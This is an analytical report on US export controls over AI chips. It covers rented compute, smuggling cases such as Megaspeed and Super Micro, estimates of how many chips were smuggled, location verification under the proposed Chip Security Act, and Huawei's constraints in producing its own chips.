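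How export controls apply to rented chips depends largely on who counts as the recipient. Suppose a Malaysian company buys 5,000 chips for a single Chinese tenant, which chose the chips, guaranteed the loan and will use all of them for as long as they last. BIS could argue that the tenant was the real end user and that the Malaysian company was only looking after the chips. That argument is much weaker for an operator that rents chips to dozens of customers by the hour.

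For ordinary rentals, the operators seem to have the better case, though it would not protect anyone who used a rental contract to disguise a sale. BIS twice published the opinion that its regulations did not cover computing power, and companies relied on that opinion when they built data centres. BIS's guidance of May 2026 also let data centres keep using the chips they had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. And if large rentals had always needed a licence, the House would have had little reason to pass a bill on remote access.

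This dispute affects the 90-day deadline. An operator that applies for a licence has to tell BIS about its existing Chinese tenants, and BIS could use that information to investigate how the chips got there. An operator that stays silent risks losing its supply of chips. BIS could make the choice easier by promising not to penalise operators for past rentals they disclose, as long as they did not conceal the tenant.

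### Whether operators can know who owns a customer

A tenant at the limit of 758 H100s would pay over $13 million a year, assuming a price of $2 an hour for each chip. An operator would normally check a company's finances before signing a contract that large, and asking who its ultimate parent is would add little work. Banks have long had to identify who owns their customers.

Resellers make this harder. An operator may rent chips to a cloud company in Singapore that divides the capacity among its own clients, some of them hidden behind newly registered companies. The operator can demand a list of these clients but has few ways to check it. It could watch for logins from China, but a client can hide them by routing its connection through another country.

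A company can also move its headquarters, as the AI start-up Manus did in 2025 when it relocated from Beijing to Singapore. Such a company may fall outside a test based on headquarters if it has no Chinese parent, even though its founders, investors and engineers may still be largely Chinese. An operator that looks into ownership and control, as BIS expects, would notice these links but would then have to judge whether the move was genuine.

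The knowledge standard will probably catch operators that build data centres around one big Chinese tenant, because so many people have to know about the arrangement. It will be much less effective against many medium-sized contracts signed through intermediaries.

### What remains open

The most surprising gap is in the United States, where Chinese companies may still build data centres and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out. Section 744.24 applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and an American company that installs a chip in Texas does none of these. A Chinese developer could therefore rent 10,000 H100s in Texas but not in Johor. American authorities can at least inspect a site in Texas and question its staff. Closing this gap would probably require something like the Remote Access Security Act.

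Chinese companies can also rent less than 12 million TPP at each of several unrelated data centres. Training one large model across them would be slow, because the sites would have to exchange results over long distances. Running a finished model, known as inference, is much easier to divide, since each site can run its own copy and answer different users. The limit therefore restricts training more than inference.

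The control does not cover chips below the limits in 3A090, such as Nvidia's H20, however many a tenant rents. Outside the five listed countries, an operator that claims to have no Chinese tenants can still often buy advanced chips without a licence. Some of the rental business may move to those countries, where BIS would have to rely on exporters' checks or add the country to its list.

### Whether customers will turn to other chips

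Nvidia and Microsoft opposed the Diffusion Rule, arguing that foreign buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not rely on American ones. The same objection applies here, and Malaysia was an early test. In May 2025, days after BIS issued its warning about Huawei's Ascend chips, a Malaysian deputy minister announced an AI project that would run on 3,000 of them. Within days, the trade ministry described the project as a private venture in which the government had no part.

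Huawei also has few chips to spare, because Chinese companies want more than it can make. An operator in Johor that lost access to Nvidia's chips in November 2026 could not simply order the same computing power from Huawei. Most operators are more likely to apply for licences, look for tenants outside China or sell to an American cloud company. That could change within a few years if Huawei increases production and BIS is slow to approve licences, since operators will not leave buildings empty indefinitely.

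## Smuggling and enforcement

A licence for a data centre in Johor does little to keep chips out of China if someone moves the servers to Shenzhen a month later. Smugglers have probably taken hundreds of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips into China since 2022, but courts have confirmed only a small part of this. The rest of the evidence comes from charges not yet tested in court, news reports and trade records.

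### How BIS enforces the rules

Exporters do most of the checking. BIS expects them to screen everyone involved in a sale against the Entity List and similar lists, and to watch for "red flags", such as a buyer with no history in the business or a delivery address that belongs to a freight forwarder. They have to resolve any red flag they see before shipping.

Nvidia inspects some large installations itself. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a smuggling study by the research institute Epoch AI, describes a $120 million order that a broker arranged for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. But Nvidia often sells through server makers and distributors, so its staff may never deal with the final buyer.

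BIS officials also carry out end-use checks. They visit a buyer before granting a licence, or after delivery to see whether the goods are where they should be. BIS has about a dozen export control officers abroad for this work. In 2024 one officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Visits in China need the cooperation of the Chinese commerce ministry.

The Bureau of Industry and Security had roughly 600 staff in 2024, about 150 of them criminal investigators. Its budget was $191 million in the 2025 fiscal year, and Congress raised it to $235 million for 2026. Over three years, one customer in Southeast Asia bought Nvidia hardware worth about twenty times the bureau's 2026 budget.

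BIS can fine a company for an unlicensed shipment even if it made an honest mistake. The limit is about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also bar the company from dealing in American goods. The law separately forbids anyone to sell, move, finance or service an item knowing that it is part of a violation, and the EAR's broad definition of "knowledge" applies here too. To send someone to prison, prosecutors must prove that the person broke the law wilfully. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation.

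In a joint statement with Commerce on 17 November, the Department of Justice (2026) announced that prosecutors under President Trump had charged seventeen people in six chip-smuggling investigations. The departments also claimed an "eighteen-fold increase" in export-control penalties over the Biden administration, but did not explain the comparison. BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023, so if the departments were comparing totals, the Trump administration's total would have to exceed $5 billion.

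### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is the customer that spent so much on Nvidia hardware. It put the servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rentals were generally legal before November 2026. American officials suspect that some of the chips also went to China.

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion from 2023 to November 2025, according to Grunewald. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips, but could not find the other 50,000 or so. Nvidia told officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

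Nvidia later visited more Megaspeed warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many it found there. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one". Megaspeed denies smuggling. The missing servers may have been in storage, but Nvidia has a commercial interest in that explanation. An independent check of serial numbers would be better evidence, but nobody has published one.

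The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, according to the joint statement. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

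How the case moved from the Commerce Department to the Justice Department is disputed. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises a New York Times report based on unnamed officials. Nvidia's general counsel reportedly emailed BIS staff about the case in August 2025, saying that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had given permission. The staff declined to meet, and Kessler told them to handle the matter "strictly by the book". Commerce later paused its work at the Justice Department's request.

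The headline *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the pause to the lawyer's contact. The timing alone does not show that the contact caused the pause, because prosecutors often ask other agencies to stand aside. Democrats on two House committees asked Commerce for its records by 1 December, according to *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026).

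Prosecutors had announced no charges by 1 December. BIS had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List by 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026), although a listing requires much less evidence than a conviction. Nvidia's "no sell" list stops Nvidia's own sales but does not bind other suppliers. Singapore asked Washington for help in September 2025 and complained that it had received "limited information or assistance".

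Megaspeed may also have broken the rules without moving any chips to China. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the Washington research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) traced the company's owners and found that they may have ties to China. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent is based there, the 2023 headquarters requirement applied to its purchases.

### The Super Micro case and other American prosecutions

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the Californian server maker Super Micro, with smuggling AI servers to China. They allege that the defendants sent about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a Southeast Asian company acting as a front, and that brokers moved most of the servers to China. They also allege that the defendants filled a warehouse with dummy servers for inspectors to find. The indictment did not charge Super Micro itself.

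Epoch AI points out that prosecutors traced only $510 million worth of the servers explicitly to China, all of it in April and May 2025. The prosecutors also allege that the front company could not have stored or used everything it bought. Grunewald makes a similar calculation for OBON, a Bangkok company that reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers in this case. A supplier could have worked out before shipping that those servers would need over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

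Private messages can help prosecutors show that defendants knew what they were doing. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes such messages in several cases, including Super Micro's.

The American cases with guilty pleas are much smaller. Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI reports that 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China. Prosecutors' allegations in other cases involve about 1,600 H100s at ALX Solutions, a Californian company, and 400 older A100s at Janford Realtor, a Florida company registered as an estate agency.

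### Cases in Singapore, Malaysia and China

In early 2025 Singapore arrested nine people and charged three of them with fraud over $390 million worth of servers, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia Chip Flows Under Scrutiny As Malaysia Moves To Tighten Regulations*. Prosecutors said the servers were Dell and Super Micro machines, and investigators suspected they had gone to China through Malaysia. One defendant, who has pleaded not guilty, is the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia. Singapore does not enforce American export controls as such, so prosecutors charged the three with deceiving the suppliers about who would use the servers.

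In March 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025), and Malaysia introduced its permit rule that July. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers worth S$16.7 million, declared as "computer components" (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). In October officers intercepted another shipment, worth $12.2 million and declared as electrical components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Both shipments were bound for other Asian destinations.

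Malaysia plans to review past AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). It has a lot to lose from suspicions of chip smuggling. Bankers said lenders had held up about half of the financing deals for planned data centres even before the November rule (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). On 30 November, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had shipped to Malaysia a server that later turned up in Shanghai with banned Nvidia chips inside (TechSpot, 2026, *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*). This shows the server's route, but not who moved it or whether Gigabyte had reason to suspect the buyer.

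Some of the evidence comes from inside China, where selling and using these chips is legal. According to Chinese financing filings, Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, rented banned Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor. The distributor had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. Kondi found records of Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry, so this small case is more relevant to BIS's military justification than most of the larger ones.

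### Estimates from known cases and brokers

Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It converted other chips into H100s by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic.

One way to estimate smuggling to China is to count the chips that allegedly left the legal supply chain. The known cases add up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents, nearly 90 per cent of them from Super Micro and Megaspeed. Epoch AI lowers this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling.

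A simplified version of Epoch AI's estimate shows how much it depends on the assumptions. If three quarters of the Super Micro servers and half of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China, the 282,000 falls to about 190,000. If 80 per cent of the reporting is accurate, about 150,000 remain. If investigators and reporters detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is four times that, or about 600,000. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000. The detection rate affects the result most, and Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud because nobody has measured it for chips.

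The other method starts with the brokers who sell the chips in China. In 2024 reporters found 70 to 100 sellers, some offering dozens of chips and others thousands. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of sellers by their likely sales, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gives a median estimate of about 700,000.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier used the broker method to estimate that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk extended that work through 2025 and estimated 452,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because Epoch assumes that more of the smuggled chips were newer, faster models. All three estimates rely on much of the same reporting and on methods that CNAS developed, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement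 between independent estimates would be.

### The gap in the trade records

A shipment of servers from Malaysia to China should appear in both countries' statistics, as a Malaysian export and as a Chinese import. Both governments use the same international product codes, so their figures are comparable. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, compares them for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, $3.2 billion more than the $0.6 billion of exports that Malaysia recorded.

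Smuggling could produce such a gap because a smuggler has reason to mislead only Malaysian customs, where an honest declaration could lead officers to stop the shipment. The same servers are legal in China. The two Malaysian seizures in 2026 fit this pattern, since the declarations hid that the goods were servers. If the whole gap were AI chips at $25,000 each, roughly the price in the Aperia case, it would amount to about 128,000 chips, or about half that at black-market prices, which can be twice as high.

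The gap also has innocent explanations. Importers usually include freight and insurance in the value and exporters don't, though this would explain only a small part of the gap. Goods that leave one country in December may arrive in January. The product code also covers ordinary servers, which a company can export to China without a licence.

The most important innocent explanation is that the two countries may record different things. Nanos and colleagues explain that an importing country such as China records where goods were made, while the exporting country records where it sends them. If a Malaysian factory makes an ordinary server and a dealer sells it to China through Singapore, China counts an import from Malaysia and Malaysia counts an export to Singapore. Enough of that trade would produce a large gap without any smuggling. An analyst could test this by checking how many servers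 Malaysia exports to Singapore and Hong Kong.

The same practice can also hide smuggling. A server made in Taiwan and smuggled through Malaysia should appear in China's records as Taiwanese, so a comparison of Chinese and Malaysian figures would miss it. The $3.2 billion could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of smuggling through Malaysia.

### Why other estimates are so different

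Nanos and colleagues, at the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At about 1.25 kilowatts for each H100 and its share of the server, that would be 1.2 million H100s. They say far more chips leave the supply chain than they can find in data centres outside China. With this method, they could mistake chips in warehouses or unreported data centres elsewhere for chips in China. SemiAnalysis sells the detailed data to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check the total.

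The public part of their evidence is a larger trade gap. For servers sent from Taiwan to China, China reports 75 times as much trade as Taiwan does. They expect some mismatch for the reasons above, so they also look at unit prices. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than most ordinary servers. Many therefore probably contained AI chips, but the prices can't show whether a particular chip needed a licence or had one.

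At the other extreme, Kondi found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China from 2023 to 2025. Kondi counted only chips named explicitly in the records, and careful smugglers would leave the names out. The report identifies three pathways: direct purchases by Chinese institutions, diversion through other Asian countries, and companies with hidden owners, such as Megaspeed. It does not estimate the total amount smuggled.

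| Source | Period | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Smuggled chips, estimated from brokers' sales | 140,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | CNAS's estimate, extended | 452,000 H100 equivalents |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | Known cases and brokers' sales, adjusted for what nobody detected | 660,000 H100 equivalents |
| Juniewicz | 2024 and 2025 | Difference between Chinese and Malaysian trade records | $3.2 billion |
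| Nanos and colleagues | To late 2026 | Chips missing from data centres outside China | More than 1.5 gigawatts |
| Kondi | 2023 to January 2026 | Restricted chips named in public records | $15.1 million |

Epoch AI's range is the most useful of these because Epoch states its assumptions and allows for both false allegations and undetected smuggling. But the range ends in 2025. Since then, several large alleged operations have been disrupted and prices inside China have risen, so smuggling could have either risen or fallen in 2026.

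### How a chip could prove where it is

The main proposal for improving enforcement is location verification, in which a chip regularly proves that it is close to a computer whose position the checker knows. The method relies on the time that a signal takes to travel:

1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the maker built into it, and sends it back.
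3. The server checks the signature and measures the time between sending the number and receiving the answer.

The delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore messages a chip and gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond, the chip would have to be within 750 kilometres. At that speed, a reply from a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds.

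A smuggler can delay the chip's answer but can't make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. A fast answer therefore proves that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may only mean that the network is congested. The random number prevents a smuggler from preparing answers in advance, and the signature prevents another device from answering for the chip, as long as nobody has extracted the key.

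The test works well in Malaysia and Singapore because they are far from China, but it is less useful near the border. A chip that answered a server in Hanoi in 5 milliseconds could still be in Nanning, a Chinese city just over 300 kilometres away. Several servers in different places would narrow down the location, but each would need a fast connection to the chip.

A chip that never responds to a location check may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage or on a network that its owner keeps off the internet for security, so someone still has to inspect the site. The checks would help BIS's few officers decide which sites to visit first, a large improvement on choosing them from paperwork. They would not detect a Chinese company renting a chip that really is in Johor.

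### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such checks, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the act's main requirement, which is that within a year of enactment the Commerce Secretary must require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go to or move within foreign countries. The mechanism must allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect.

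Under the act, Commerce could choose inspections or written statements from companies instead of location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Both options are much weaker. A company willing to smuggle chips would also be willing to sign a false statement. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that the inspections need only be "periodic", which would give owners time to prepare for them. The allegation about dummy servers in the Super Micro case supports her argument for surprise visits.

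The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and a sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

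Supporters have been trying to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Political Wire reported that Senator Scott had endorsed chip measures, and his endorsement improved the act's chances. The act was not yet law in early December.

The government could also act without the bill. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the Commerce Department to explore location verification. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Senator Tom Cotton, who introduced the Senate bill, suggested a trial in Malaysia and faster customs clearance for chips with anti-diversion features (Cotton (2025)). Faster clearance would give honest buyers a reason to accept the checks voluntarily.

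### Nvidia's own tracking

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software lets data-centre operators monitor their chips. It can estimate a chip's location from the delay in communication with Nvidia's servers. The software was designed to be optional, so a smuggler would not install it. It would be more effective against smuggling if Nvidia made it a condition of sale and withheld repairs and new chips from customers whose machines stopped reporting.

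Pressure on Nvidia to do more about chip smuggling increased in November. Jensen Huang had said for years that there was no evidence of AI chip smuggling. He resigned on 12 November over a scandal involving Megaspeed, a customer, and the board brought him back on 23 November. *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* (Occhino, 2026) reports that three House committees and the Senate Banking Committee then planned to question him. *Jensen Huang jokes about brief exit from Nvidia* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that his testimony set out new security measures, including Fleet Intelligence.

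### Security risks and Chinese suspicion

Critics of tracking worry that any feature that lets an outsider contact a chip could also let hackers in. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that building back doors or "kill switches" into chips would create dangerous vulnerabilities. A location check doesn't need either, because the chip only has to sign a random number and doesn't have to reveal its data or accept commands. But the signing key and the software around it would become targets, and a flaw in them could affect millions of chips at once. Independent experts would need to inspect the design before governments and banks could be expected to trust it.

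China's internet regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features when it summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20. The accusation suited Beijing's aim of moving buyers to domestic chips, so it may not reflect a real fear of surveillance. But customers in other countries may share the suspicion, particularly if they think a future American government might turn location tracking into a way to disable their chips.

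Location checks would also do little about the chips that smugglers have already moved. Nvidia could add the feature to some older models through a software update, but their owners in China could refuse to install it.

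## Where China's AI computing power comes from

Grunewald concluded in November 2026 that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad probably make up almost half of the computing power that Chinese AI companies can use. Calculating this share requires estimating every source of chips, and smugglers and cloud companies publish nothing about theirs. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the spring of 2026, is the fullest public attempt and shows how wide the error range is.

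### Counting the chips

ChinaTalk's analyst, Aqib Zakaria, counted chips in H100 equivalents, the unit that Epoch AI used for smuggled chips.

| Source | H100 equivalents | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought before October 2022 | 63,000 | see below | 2% |
| Foreign chips built to fit the controls | 400,000 | see below | 14% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
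| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

Smuggled and rented chips make up 52 per cent of this total, slightly more than Grunewald's "almost half". If the other sources stayed the same, the share would be 37 per cent with both at the bottom of their ranges and 70 per cent with both at the top.

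Legal purchases are the most certain part because Nvidia and AMD report their sales. Their combined range is 395,000 to 570,000. Most of that computing power came from Nvidia's A800, H800 and H20 and AMD's MI308X. Chinese buyers bought about 1.5 million H20s. ChinaTalk left out the licensed H200s, but Grunewald thinks about 40,000 have reached the mainland, which would add less than 2 per cent.

For rented chips, Zakaria listed the data centres abroad that Chinese companies are known to use, gave each a range of possible sizes and added an allowance for undiscovered ones. The largest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance. He asked the four biggest American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese customers, and none would tell him. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, American cloud providers hold about 16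 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide since 2022. If Chinese companies rented 5 per cent of those, they would have 800,000, and 10 per cent would give them 1.6 million, not counting any chips rented from Asian operators.

The smuggling estimate is nearly as uncertain. Zakaria's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when prosecutors announced the Super Micro case. Grunewald has since described an allegation that one Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips, some of which may be part of known cases. Smuggled and rented chips would make up 55 per cent of the total under Epoch AI's higher smuggling estimate of 660,000, and 62 per cent under the 1.2 million implied by the power figure from Nanos and colleagues. Smuggling was probably less important at first. CNAS (2025) estimated that smuggled chips provided 10 per cent of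 the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent.

There are two rough checks on the total. Nick Corvino estimated for ChinaTalk how much computing power China's AI developers would need for the work they do, and also arrived at 2.8 million. He worked separately from Zakaria, but he admits that his method involved more guesswork, so the close match is partly luck. A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second) at the end of 2025. If those are 16-bit operations, they equal about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China. If they are 8-bit operations, they equal about 800,000.

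Each source's share also depends on how chips are compared. An H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100 by processing speed, although its memory is faster. If chips were compared by memory speed, China's H20s would equal almost 1.8 million H100s and be its largest source of computing power, while smuggled and rented chips would make up well under half. Memory speed matters more for running finished models than for training them, so Grunewald's finding is a better guide to training.

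By any of these counts, the United States has far more. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives figures that Epoch AI published in October. The United States acquired 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power from 2022 onwards, and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the chips but only 10 per cent of the computing power, because many of its chips are slow. Epoch AI relied mainly on customs records, which show where a chip goes but not who rents it. That may be why its figure for China is lower than the 14 per cent implied by ChinaTalk's total.

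### How domestic the domestic chips are

ChinaTalk estimates that Huawei's Ascend processors account for more than three quarters of Chinese-made computing power. Alibaba's chip company T-Head comes next with 70,500 H100 equivalents, then Cambricon with 44,000.

Many of China's domestic AI chips contain foreign parts. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main chip in 2025, accounts for over half of the domestic total. Epoch AI, in a 2026 study of Huawei's plans, cites a teardown of the chip that found dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung or SK Hynix. If all the 910Cs had TSMC dies, chips with Chinese-made processors would supply only about 14 per cent of China's computing power. Huawei got those dies through Sophgo and can no longer order more that way. Its future production depends on SMIC and on Chinese memory.

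### From wafer to working processor

SMIC prints many dies on each silicon wafer and then cuts them apart. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 80 of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies. Huawei shrank the die to about 400 square millimetres for this year's chip, the Ascend 950, so a wafer holds about 143. Each processor needs two dies.

Some dies don't work, because a speck of dust or a printing error can ruin a circuit. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect:

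share of dies that work = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)

In an example from Epoch AI, if 70 per cent of the chips work for a Huawei phone chip measuring 137 square millimetres, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate. By the same calculation, about 18 per cent of the 910C's dies and about 35 per cent of the 950's would work. SMIC would therefore get enough good dies from one wafer for 7 of the older processors or 25 of the newer ones. The 70 per cent figure is an assumption, and chipmakers can often rescue a flawed die by switching off the faulty part, but the example shows why Huawei chose smaller dies.

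SMIC's chips have defects partly because it uses deep ultraviolet machines instead of EUV ones, so it has to expose the same layer several times. Each extra exposure takes machine time and must line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase this density by only 20 per cent, and doubts that China will have its own EUV machines before 2030.

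Even so, SMIC can probably make more dies than Huawei can use. SemiAnalysis conservatively forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. If Huawei got 20,000 of those wafers a month, it would have enough dies for 6 million processors a year at the yields in the example above. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to finish 1.5 million in 2026.

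### The memory bottleneck

Huawei can't finish more processors because it doesn't have enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). To make a stack of HBM, a memory company bonds at least eight memory dies on top of each other, and a single bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer had a 95 per cent chance of working, 66 per cent of eight-layer stacks would work but only 54 per cent of twelve-layer ones. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is probably still making eight-layer stacks.

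Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks before the American control took effect. Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of that stockpile this year, and estimates the following mix for Huawei's 2026 production:

| Chip | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
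| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Huawei has adapted its designs to its shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its 950PR and 950DT chips share the same processor, but the 950PR has less than half the memory speed and is meant for processing long prompts. Huawei keeps its HBM for the 950DT, which is better at generating answers.

CXMT is expanding its HBM production quickly. SemiAnalysis, whose estimates Epoch AI uses, estimates that CXMT was devoting 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and will devote 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 55,000 at the end of 2027. But a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished AI chip, so most of the 2026 expansion will not affect Huawei's sales until 2027.

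Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 would match the computing power of about 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has a lower estimate for Huawei of 1 to 2 per cent of American production, according to the Hudson Institute.

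Epoch AI calculates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. This understates what Huawei can build from Chinese parts because it leaves out the 950PR, which would raise the 2026 figure to about 2 per cent.

### An Ascend and a Blackwell side by side

The Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, compared with 13.5 quadrillion for Nvidia's B300. At 8 bits, the 950DT is about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. By Epoch AI's measure, it is also about a third slower than the 910C because its dies are smaller.

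The 950DT compares better on memory and price. It reads 4 terabytes a second from memory, half as much as Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI assumes it costs about $20,000, compared with $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, the two chips would provide equal memory speed per dollar, but the B300 would provide 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar.

Huawei tries to make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of the 910C processors across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips in one rack. The Huawei system has about 1.6 times the 16-bit processing power of a rack of Nvidia's B200s, but draws nearly four times as much electricity, about 560 kilowatts. It therefore uses more than twice as much electricity for the same calculation. This is less of a problem for China than for most countries because it has plenty of electricity, but the extra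 chips and optical cables also add parts that can fail.

Huawei planned to ship a system of 8,192 chips by the end of 2026. All 72 chips in Nvidia's rack can exchange data at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't do that with thousands of chips, so data between distant chips has to pass through shared links that may be congested. The design suits models made of many small "expert" networks, which operators can spread over many chips. Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show how well the system works for other models.

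Huawei's largest sites are still small by American standards. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study Huawei's flagship campus in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that the campus has up to 286 megawatts of capacity for AI equipment, but only about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee.

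Software widens the gap, because most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei has since released much of CANN's code and made the way the 950 runs programs more like Nvidia's. Epoch AI thinks CANN could become competitive, because Chinese developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips have a strong reason to find and fix its faults.

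### Did the controls speed up Chinese substitution?

Critics of the controls point to Nvidia's shrinking share of the Chinese market. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that the share fell from roughly 95 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent in 2025, when Chinese companies had 41 per cent. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese chips had more than half the market by July 2026.

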